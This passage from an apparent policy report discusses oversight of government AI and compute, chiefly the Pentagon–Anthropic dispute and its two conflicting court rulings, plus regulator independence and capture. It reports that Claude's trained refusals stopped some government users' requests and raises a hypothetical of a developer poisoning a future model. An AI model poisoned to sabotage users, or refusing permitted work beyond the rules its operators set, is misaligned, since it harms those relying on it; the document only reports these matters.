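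The government resigned in January 2021 and promised at least €30,000 to each affected parent. The country's data protection authority, which had separately found the use of nationality discriminatory, fined the tax authority €2.75 million. The fine was paid out of public money and mattered far less than the resignation and the compensation.

The scandal also led to regular audits. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that only three met its basic requirements. Two years later it counted 433 AI systems in central government. Departments had not assessed the risks of more than half of them, and only 5 per cent appeared in the public register. An auditor can't examine a system it doesn't know about, so a complete register should come before any detailed audit.

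### The case for secrecy and speed

Governments have good reasons to resist some of these limits. In June 2026 Trump used the Defense Production Act after the war with Iran had strained US stocks of missiles, including critical interceptors (The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026)). Waiting months for a committee could have left soldiers without protection. An enemy can also learn what a model is for from a published contract, and a detailed log would be valuable to foreign spies.

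These reasons justify changing who sees the information and when, but rarely justify keeping it from everyone. A small committee with security clearance can examine a secret contract. In urgent cases, British ministers can issue an interception warrant at once, but it lapses unless a judicial commissioner approves it within three working days. The same arrangement would suit chips. A ministry could take them immediately in an emergency, but would lose them after a week if the approving body refused. Inspectors could read the logs inside a secure building so that no copy leaves.

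Secrecy also has drawbacks for the government, because a minister who receives only favourable reports from a secret programme may not learn that it is failing until the failure becomes public.

### A ministry asks for a quarter of a provider's chips

Suppose a defence ministry asks for exclusive access to the country's leading model for a year, along with a quarter of one provider's 200,000 H100-equivalents. It says it will use them to translate intercepted messages and plan supplies. Using those 50,000 chips for a year comes to 438 million chip-hours, which would cost $876 million at $2 an hour. The approvals could work as follows.

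| Decision | Who approves | What officials record | What would reveal misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the ministry needs the chips | Finance ministry | The tasks, and the chips each one needs | Work that matches none of the tasks |
| The money | Legislature, or a cleared committee | The full price and the end date | Several contracts just below the limit for notifying the legislature |
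| Taking chips from other customers | A body outside the ministry | Who loses capacity and for how long | Idle chips while hospitals wait |
| Exclusive use of the model | Legislature, with advice from the competition authority | Why ordinary access is not enough | Officials using it for party work |
| Searches about people in the country | A judge or independent commissioner | The warrant for each search | Searches without a warrant, or for journalists and judges |
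| Use of force | A named commander, within limits set by law | The evidence, the approver and the time spent | Approvals that take seconds |
| Renewal | Legislature, after an audit | The auditor's findings | A new contract signed before the audit |

The committee should probably approve the chips, perhaps fewer of them, and refuse exclusivity. The ministry can translate messages just as well if others use the same model. Exclusive access would leave legislators, auditors and courts with weaker tools than the ministry they are checking, and it is one of the main dangers in the argument about AI-enabled coups. If the committee did allow exclusive access for a short period, it should give the audit office the same access.

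An inspector could also check whether the ministry was secretly training a model of its own. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 50,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days. The inspector could not tell this run from translation work by reading the electricity meter, but the provider's scheduling records would show one job occupying nearly all the chips for eight weeks. The provider should keep its own copy of those records and send it straight to the inspector, because the ministry could delete the job if it controlled the only copy.

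### China and the United Arab Emirates

In China the state can direct companies without most of these steps. Regulators reportedly told large technology companies in September 2025 to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. State bodies also hold small stakes with special rights in some of those companies' subsidiaries, and the 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. A ministry that wanted a quarter of a provider's chips would mainly need the support of more senior officials.

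China has some of the procedures in the table. Its audit office regularly exposes officials who misuse public money, and its data protection law applies to government departments as well as companies. Citizens can sue over individual official decisions, but courts cannot hear cases about acts of national defence or strike down general rules, and the Communist Party supervises the judges. In 2017 the president of the country's highest court publicly rejected judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. The audit office answers to the government and to a party commission led by Xi Jinping, so he can use it to control officials, but it cannot check his own power.

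In the United Arab Emirates, one person can hold several of the roles in the table. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed is the national security adviser, chairs the AI company G42, leads Abu Dhabi's council on AI and is the president's brother. The federal data protection law exempts government bodies. The Federal National Council can question ministers and discuss laws, but it cannot block them. Foreign investors have better protection because Abu Dhabi's financial centre has a commercial court where foreign judges apply English law, but a resident who suspected illegal surveillance could not use that court against the security service.

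The US government is the strongest outside check on the UAE's compute. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. American officials can therefore get information about those chips that UAE residents cannot. But they mainly want to keep the technology from China, and care much less about how the UAE treats its own people.

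Logs, chip counts and internal audits can work in a democracy or an autocracy, since autocrats also want to know what their subordinates are doing. Approval by a judge, notice to a legislature and protection for whistleblowers depend on people whom the ruler cannot easily dismiss. Democracies can lose that independence too. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. Their offices still had the power to read the logs, but their successors knew that they could be dismissed if they displeased the president.

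## What courts can review and undo

Federal judges in the United States are much harder to dismiss than inspectors general, and they can cancel a government decision instead of only criticising it. But they can act only when someone brings a case. The case needs a person entitled to sue, a decision the court may review, a legal standard for judging that decision, and a remedy that would help. The outcome of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which two courts decided in opposite ways within a month, depended on almost all of these requirements.

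### What a court needs before it can act

A person has standing to sue in a US federal court if the defendant has caused them a concrete injury, or is about to, and the court could remedy it. A company that loses a contract has standing, but objecting to government surveillance is not enough. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared the government was intercepting their calls lacked standing, because they could not show that it was doing so or was about to.

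Most challenges to federal agencies use the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It covers final decisions with legal consequences, so people usually cannot use it to challenge a threat or a draft. The Act does not cover the president, so people who object to a presidential order normally sue the officials who carry it out. The court asks whether the agency had the legal power to act, followed the required steps and gave a reason that fits the evidence. The reason also has to be the real one. In 2019 the Supreme Court kept a citizenship question off the census because the official explanation seemed contrived.

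If the agency loses, the court can set the decision aside, order officials not to carry it out, or send it back for correction while leaving it in force.

British courts are less strict about who may sue. A campaign group with a "sufficient interest" can often challenge a ministry, but normally must do so within three months. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

### When judges defer

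Deference means that a court accepts another body's judgement on a matter that body knows better or is responsible for deciding. Judges defer least on the meaning of a statute, which American courts have had to decide for themselves since *Loper Bright* (2024). Judges defer most on predictions about national security, because they have no intelligence service and are not held responsible if a mistake gets soldiers killed.

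Constitutional claims fall in between. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court relied heavily on the government's predictions about terrorism, but added that security concerns do not excuse judges from their role. Deference is sensible when officials have actually made a security judgement, but it also gives them a reason to describe an ordinary dispute as a security matter.

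### From a contract to a security designation

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and eventually allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI picks a target and launches the strike itself. Both bans were in place when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of checks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

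In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance laws with AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

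Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on the 27th. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier's products from government systems on security grounds. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the bans.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

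Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, then wrote a four-page memo dated 2 March to justify the designation, and Hegseth formally made it on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

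### One designation under two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and each leads to a different court. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

Congress passed the older statute, section 3252, in 2010 to protect the Pentagon's national security systems. Anthropic challenged the designation under that statute in the federal trial court in San Francisco. The newer statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit explained that a company excluded under this Act has 60 days to petition that court, the federal appeals court in Washington, and that no other court may review the exclusion.

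The 2010 statute defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The 2018 Act uses similar wording but refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, adds the extraction of data, and replaces "otherwise subvert" with "otherwise manipulate".

### The ruling in San Francisco

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. To prove that the government had retaliated against its speech, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected the speech, that the penalty would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the penalty. The government could still defeat the retaliation claim by proving that it would have imposed the same penalty without the speech.

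Lin found the motive in the officials' own words. In his memo, Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The two bans had been in force for about two years, during which the Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concerns about the company.

The memo also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. In sworn statements, Anthropic's staff replied that the company cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before approving it. These technical findings come from Anthropic's own witnesses, and no independent expert examined the model for the court, but the government had the chance to dispute them and did not. Instead, it raised the risk that Anthropic might poison a future version.

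The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the 2010 statute and its own regulations require. Hegseth told Congress that no less intrusive measure was available but didn't discuss any alternatives. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael. Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation, because nobody had shown that the matter was urgent.

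The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded the president's powers and accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

### The ruling in Washington

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 Act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

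The majority relied heavily on dictionary meanings, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account from a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court. To "manipulate" a system meant to arrange, operate or control it skilfully, and to "deny" meant to decline to grant or allow. Neither definition requires a bad motive, and Katsas and Rao were concerned with "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

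They found ample evidence of a risk in this sense. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and these restrictions had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation.

Lin seems to have considered some of the same incidents and found them harmless. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In another, an Anthropic executive questioned how the military had used Claude in an operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

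The majority rejected the free speech claim because the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not on its support for regulating AI. It also found that prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards were enough.

Deference clearly played a part. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Katsas and Rao asked at the May hearing whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all. Their ruling left it to the president and the secretary to "determine how best to balance the competing risks", according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). But the definition of supply chain risk probably mattered more. If a supplier can be a risk without meaning any harm, a limit it has openly stated is enough to make it one, and the Pentagon has to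 predict little about what the supplier will do.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented only on the definition. She thought Congress aimed the Act at "nefarious actors" who deceive their customers. Under the majority's reading, a contractor is a risk if it is able and willing to enforce a limit that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. That reading would arguably also cover a software company that suspends customers who don't pay.

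The statute's text offers support for both sides. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the others do not require malice. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and judges often interpret a general phrase by the words before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when the statute itself describes the threats Congress had in mind.

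### A careful buyer or a vengeful state

A military buyer needs to know that a product will work when soldiers depend on it. Michael testified that Anthropic had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. An army would not buy radios on those terms, even if the maker had admirable reasons. Unlike Anthropic, the Pentagon also answers to elected leaders. Ending only the direct contract would have left Claude in other military contractors' products, which is a reason to exclude it from subcontracts too. Fox News reported that the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the D.C. Circuit's order "a resounding victory for military readiness" when the court declined to suspend the exclusion in April.

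This explains why the Pentagon might remove Claude from its own systems, but not why the housing finance agency had to stop using it or why a company that makes army boots could not use Claude for its accounts.

Another reading is that the government used its buying power to punish a company for setting limits and defending them in public. Within three days, Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude because it was essential to national security, then called the company a danger to national security. Michael was still trying to close a deal after the designation. By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was already using it, according to news reports that Lin cites. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026), written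 for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, criticises the officials' "flimsy" allegations and hostile posts. If the tactic works, other developers may accept terms they consider dangerous. Government contractors told Lin's court that they feared similar treatment.

The difficulty with this account is that Anthropic's speech and its bargaining position were nearly the same. Hegseth's ultimatum demanded that Anthropic accept a contract term, not that it stay silent, and the Pentagon might also have designated a company that refused the term quietly.

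Each account seems to fit different acts. The evidence of punishment is strongest for the two orders of 27 February, which reached far beyond military systems. The buyer's argument is strongest for the Pentagon's own use of Claude. The formal designation is harder to classify because it protected military systems from a supplier the Pentagon distrusted but used a label meant for saboteurs.

### What the two rulings settled

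| Question | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No, under the 2010 statute | Yes, under the 2018 Act |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted on a refused contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it needed one before the designation | Yes, notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough |
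| Could Hegseth ban contractors from all business with Anthropic? | No | Outside the case |
| Can agencies carry out Trump's order? | No | Outside the case |
| Must the Pentagon use Claude? | No | No |

Both rulings can be right on the statutes, because "any person" is broader than "an adversary". They are much harder to reconcile on the Constitution. They differ partly because Lin judged the posts and the designation together, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion. Neither court decided whether the government may lawfully use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

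On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians support the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). That prediction is based on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

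The government appealed Lin's preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but both sides asked that court to wait for the decision in the D.C. case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the D.C. case as ongoing in mid-November, with no settlement.

### How much the courts undid, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the designation |
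| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks the two orders and the designation under the 2010 statute | 23 |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act | 36 |
| 27 August | Lin's final ruling | 177 |
| 1 September | The Pentagon's original deadline for removing Claude | 182 |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit's ruling | 206 |

The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude had already passed when the D.C. Circuit ruled, even though the court had agreed to expedite the case and the two courts took less than seven months in total, which is quick. If Anthropic had won, the Pentagon would probably have been using other models by then, and no judge could have made it switch back.

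The preliminary rulings therefore mattered most. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a war. MeriTalk reported that the split left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies. The September ruling did not change that.

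The status of the existing contracts is less clear. The Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government told Lin that it had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts. Before Lin's first order, one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had already replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns.

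Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year on average, so by that estimate at least 95 per cent of the threatened loss would have come from other business. Anthropic made the estimate as the plaintiff, and its revenue grew after Lin blocked the measures. Even so, her order probably protected far more of Anthropic's business than the D.C. Circuit's ruling took away.

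Lin also held that sending the designation back for correction would not be enough. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had chosen that remedy for Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had listed as a military company without proper notice, so Hesai stayed on the list even though it won its case. Lin went further because she found that the designation of Anthropic violated the substance of the law as well as the procedure. But she could not compensate Anthropic for lost sales, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not allow damages.

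### What courts cannot do

Anthropic had a reason to sue, the money to do it, and support from retired officers, civil liberties groups and employees of its competitors. A developer that accepts "all lawful uses" has no similar reason to sue. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. If the terms of that deal permit something dangerous, no court will examine them until somebody with standing brings a case.

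Anthropic saw the reasons for its designation only after it sued, and the government then put the whole record on the public docket. But that record covers how officials chose a supplier, not what they do with the models. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts to Claude, so it would not know if someone broke the ban on surveillance. The people under surveillance would not know either, and after *Clapper*, suspicion would not give them standing to sue. Britain makes such challenges somewhat easier, because its Investigatory Powers Tribunal can look into a complaint from someone who cannot prove that the state watched them, if their situation put them at risk of it.

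A court can order outside experts to monitor compliance with a judgment, as the judge in the Google search case did, but it has no engineers of its own to keep testing a model. Lin's findings cover the versions of Claude that the Pentagon had already tested. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace them, and it may behave differently. If the new model refuses a lawful order in combat or helps with an unlawful one, a judge will hear about it only if somebody finds out and sues.

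## Keeping regulators independent, expert and fast enough

Unlike a judge, a regulator can open a case before anybody sues and can employ engineers to keep testing a model after the case ends. These advantages are worth little if a politician can dismiss the regulator's leaders for investigating a company the politician wants to protect, if nobody on the staff understands the model, or if the order comes after the market has changed.

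### Who can dismiss a regulator

Congress protected many American regulators from dismissal by putting them on commissions whose members the president could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*.

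The ruling directly concerns only the FTC, but dozens of other commissions, including the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, have similar protections. Those protections are now on "precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The court made an exception for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of its distinct history.

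The case for political control is that someone should answer to voters for what an agency does. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who enforce the law use the president's power, so the president must be able to dismiss them, and voters can then hold the president responsible. The FTC's five unelected commissioners have a lot of power, since the agency enforces about 80 statutes. Roberts also thought that agencies free of the president's control often just become more obedient to Congress.

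Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that Congress wanted some decisions to depend on expertise and judgement, not on who is in favour with the president. An official whom the president can fire at any moment is unlikely to resist the president. Slaughter said that presidents could now replace watchdogs with "lapdogs", according to FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*.

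Roberts's argument is strong for an agency's general priorities, such as whether to spend more on cloud computing or on medicines, but weaker for individual cases. Few voters will judge a president on one merger, but the merging companies will lobby hard over it. The president may also want something from those companies. The FTC's chairman, who now keeps his seat only as long as the president wants, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic while serving on the president's Super Intelligence Force.

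Congress could still require a minimum number of commissioners, or votes from both parties, before a commission acts. The FTC has five seats, and no party may hold more than three, so a four-vote rule would require support from at least one member of each party. That would make it harder to use the FTC against a company the president disliked. But it would also let a president protect a company by leaving seats empty, and the FTC had only two members when the court ruled.

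### Changes at the top in London and Washington

In January 2025 the British government replaced Marcus Bokkerink as chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) because it wanted the authority to do more for economic growth. His interim successor, Doug Gurr, had run Amazon's British business. The change did not stop the independent panel members investigating the cloud market from provisionally recommending, a week later, that the CMA consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. But the board decides whether to follow such a recommendation, and in 2026 the CMA turned to Microsoft's software instead. That was a reasonable choice, and there is no public evidence that Gurr's past influenced it, but his appointment gave more people reason to wonder whether it had.

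The head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division has never had legal protection from dismissal. By custom, though, the department's leaders usually left individual cases to the division. Gail Slater, who led it for 11 months, announced her departure on 12 February 2026 after the White House had asked for her resignation, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Antitrust Boss Quit as White House Sought Ouster*. Accounts of the reason conflict:

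- Semafor's *US government’s antitrust chief ousted* (2026) describes a series of lost battles with senior officials who wanted lighter regulation.
- Fox Business' *Inside Trump’s removal of DOJ antitrust chief Gail Slater* reports, from unnamed sources, that the department's leaders thought she did too little to make things affordable.

In June Trump was expected to nominate Adam Candeub, a telecommunications lawyer, to replace her (Godoy, 2026, *Trump to tap telecom regulatory lawyer as DOJ antitrust head*). Several Democratic senators questioned Candeub's independence at a hearing in August (Law360's *Senate Panel Presses DOJ Antitrust Pick On Independence*). Meanwhile, Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, had taken direct charge of the division without an announcement (Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*). Woodward later said it would be "blatantly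 unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials (Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*).

Woodward is right that the law lets the leaders decide, but they can do so openly by overruling the division in writing. This matters for AI because the same department is investigating Nvidia, and the president had just helped to reinstate its chief executive.

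### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

If a federal agency stops acting, a state may still act, as California and Delaware did over OpenAI's restructuring. The Trump administration has tried to limit state action on AI. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* adds that the administration pressured Republicans in states such as Florida and Utah and threatened to withhold federal funds. The Next Web (2026) reports that the White House opposed one Republican's bill that covered only developers above 10^26 FLOP and capped penalties at $1 million.

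An executive order binds federal agencies, but it cannot cancel a state law. Only the Constitution, a treaty or a valid federal law can do that, which is called pre-emption. The task force therefore has to argue that a state law conflicts with federal law or unconstitutionally regulates commerce between states, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) explains. Congress has passed no general AI law for a state law to conflict with. The commerce argument is also difficult, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

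The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law. According to LawSnap's *ai preemption* (2026), an unsigned legal tracker, no court had ruled by May on whether the executive order has any legal force of its own.

Congress could settle whether states may regulate AI, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year pre-emption of state laws (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). State lawmakers feared losing the power to deal with AI's worst effects, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

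Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible. Trump could veto a strict one, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the new Congress as a chance to agree on lighter rules.

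### What a country gains and loses from several regulators

Having several levels of government makes it harder for a company to escape oversight by winning over one of them. In 2025 the Justice Department settled its case against the merger of Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper, two network equipment makers, shortly before trial. A federal judge later let a group of state attorneys general take part in the court's review of the settlement. States can also try different rules. If Illinois's compulsory audits find problems that California's reports miss, other legislatures will know to copy the audits.

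The main cost of separate state laws is duplication. If 30 states each had a law that cost $200,000 a year to follow, a company would pay $6 million a year. That is 0.3 per cent of revenue for a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, but 6 per cent for one with $100 million, so a patchwork of laws could increase concentration. The revenue thresholds in the state laws prevent most of this. Conflicting duties would be worse than duplicate ones, since a company cannot publish a document in one state and keep it secret in another. States also lack access to classified information about weapons and hacking.

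A federal minimum that states may exceed would remove some duplication and keep the states as a backup. A federal maximum is simpler for companies, but if the federal agency does nothing, nobody else can step in. Three years of pre-emption would span several generations of models.

### Staff, budgets and pay

The table compares two public bodies with one developer. The figures are approximate and date from 2025 or early 2026.

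| Organisation | People | Money per year | Pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTC | 1,200 | Budget of $425 million | Up to $197,000 for most staff |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | Budget of £66 million | £65,000 to £145,000 for technical staff |
| OpenAI | 4,000 | Revenue of $13 billion | Shares worth $1.5 million on average, plus salary |

The FTC also has to deal with fraud, privacy and mergers in most other industries. In 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, brought in revenue equal to the FTC's annual budget about every nine hours. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff that year and has since sent information requests to more than 30 companies. That would leave about four people per company even if all the staff worked on enforcement, and many do not.

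The pay gap is harder to close than the gap in staff numbers. The British institute's best-paid specialists earn about $190,000 (at $1.30 to the pound), while the average OpenAI employee received nearly eight times that in shares alone, according to Wall Street Journal figures. The institute has still recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some people will accept much less money for public work. A regulator also needs far fewer people than a developer, because checking a safety test takes less work than building the model.

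Governments could charge companies for the cost of supervising them. Under its law on online platforms, the EU can charge the largest ones up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income, or up to $50 million for a company with $100 billion in profit. Fees from two such companies could more than cover the cost of a second British institute. The legislature should set the fee, so that a company cannot bargain over it during an investigation.

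### How to recognise capture

Regulatory capture means that an agency regularly serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. It need not involve bribes. Officials may spend their days with company staff, depend on company data and hope for a company job. Some warning signs are visible from outside:

- Senior officials overrule the staff on a case and give no written reasons.
- Companies negotiate with officials who have no formal role in the case.
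- The agency relies on tests that only the company can run.
- It fines small firms but settles with large ones over similar conduct.
- Its officials often come from the companies or leave to join them.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. People who understand AI chips usually learned about them at a company, and a regulator that agrees with a company may find its evidence convincing. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss therefore set a higher standard of proof. Anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended that shift.

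The antitrust division shows several of these signs. MLex reports that the department dismissed two of Slater's deputies in July 2025 in the fallout from the Hewlett Packard Enterprise merger. In early 2026 the ticketing company Live Nation reportedly negotiated with senior officials outside the division to avoid a trial, though the department denied that it had bypassed Slater (FGS Global's *Power Struggle at DOJ*). Senator Elizabeth Warren alleges that lobbyists were trying to sell merger approvals and says Slater's removal "looks like corruption" (her office's *Warren Statement on Trump DOJ Ousting Top Antitrust Official*).

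By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this evidence justifies an investigation but does not prove capture. It points to lobbying and dismissals, but does not establish whether the settlements were worse for the public than a trial would have been. A public log of meetings and the staff's original recommendation would help answer that.

A regulator could hire people who have worked for AI developers but keep them off cases about their former employer for two years. An engineer from one of the five largest developers could still inspect the other four. Refusing to hire anyone who has worked for a developer would leave the regulator with few experts.

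### Whether a ministry can judge a service and leave it

Ministries that buy AI need expertise as much as regulators do. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) reviews 72 works on how countries try to control their own AI, and argues that owning data centres and models is not enough. A ministry must also be able to judge a service without relying on the supplier. Evidence of a fault must reach someone with the authority to correct it, and a workable alternative must exist. Otherwise a state can have full legal power over a service and still be unable to change it.

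Suppose a benefits office uses a model to sort letters. It could have its own staff check 1,000 of the model's answers a month. If the error rate rose from 4 to 8 per cent after an update, the sample would almost certainly reveal it. A rise from 4 to 5 per cent could easily be chance, so the office would need to check several times as many answers to detect it. The office could also run the same letters through a competing model to see whether switching would help.

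Leaving a provider would take more work. Tran lists the likely tasks: rewriting software for another provider's interface, moving the data, replacing login and monitoring systems, rebuilding any specially trained model and retraining staff. An office that has never priced these tasks cannot credibly threaten to leave. Tran's review identifies what to look for but doesn't measure how often governments can leave, and the published national indicators it uses hardly cover the question.

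### How much the market grows during a case

The European Commission opened its cloud investigations on 18 November 2025, and Amazon and Microsoft have until June 2027, about 18.7 months later, to comply. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. Quarterly sales therefore grow by a factor of 2^(t/9) over a case that lasts *t* months, or about 4.2 for the cloud case. If sales grow steadily at that rate, about three-quarters of all the AI computing power sold by the deadline will have been sold after the case opened.

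The investigation took about 12.7 of those months, and the companies have six months to comply. Halving the time to comply would still leave the growth at a little over threefold.

The American case over Google's search monopoly took nearly five years, from the complaint in October 2020 to the remedy in September 2025. Chip sales would grow about 90-fold in that time at the rate Epoch AI estimates, although its estimate covers only the period since 2024. The case itself illustrates the problem better, because OpenAI released ChatGPT two years after the complaint, and chatbots were among the judge's main considerations by the time he chose a remedy.

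A slow decision can still be useful despite growth. Few customers switch cloud providers in any year, so a rule that makes switching easier will probably still matter in June 2027. Delay does much more harm to a developer that needs chips for a particular training run.

### Three ways to act sooner

**Interim orders** stop a practice while the investigation continues. The European Commission can issue one if it finds an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious, irreparable damage to competition. In 2019 it ordered the chip maker Broadcom to stop applying certain exclusivity terms less than four months after opening the case. At the current rate, quarterly chip sales would grow by about a third in that time. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that shut rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp, less than a month after extending an existing investigation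 to cover those terms.

The authority might stop something harmless. In 2001 the European Commission ordered the data company IMS Health to let competitors license its system for reporting drug sales. A court suspended the order within months, and the Commission later withdrew it. An order to give a rival 10,000 scarce chips would be riskier, because another customer would lose them and could not recover the lost time. An authority should therefore prefer orders that preserve the current position, such as requiring a company to keep supplying an existing customer.

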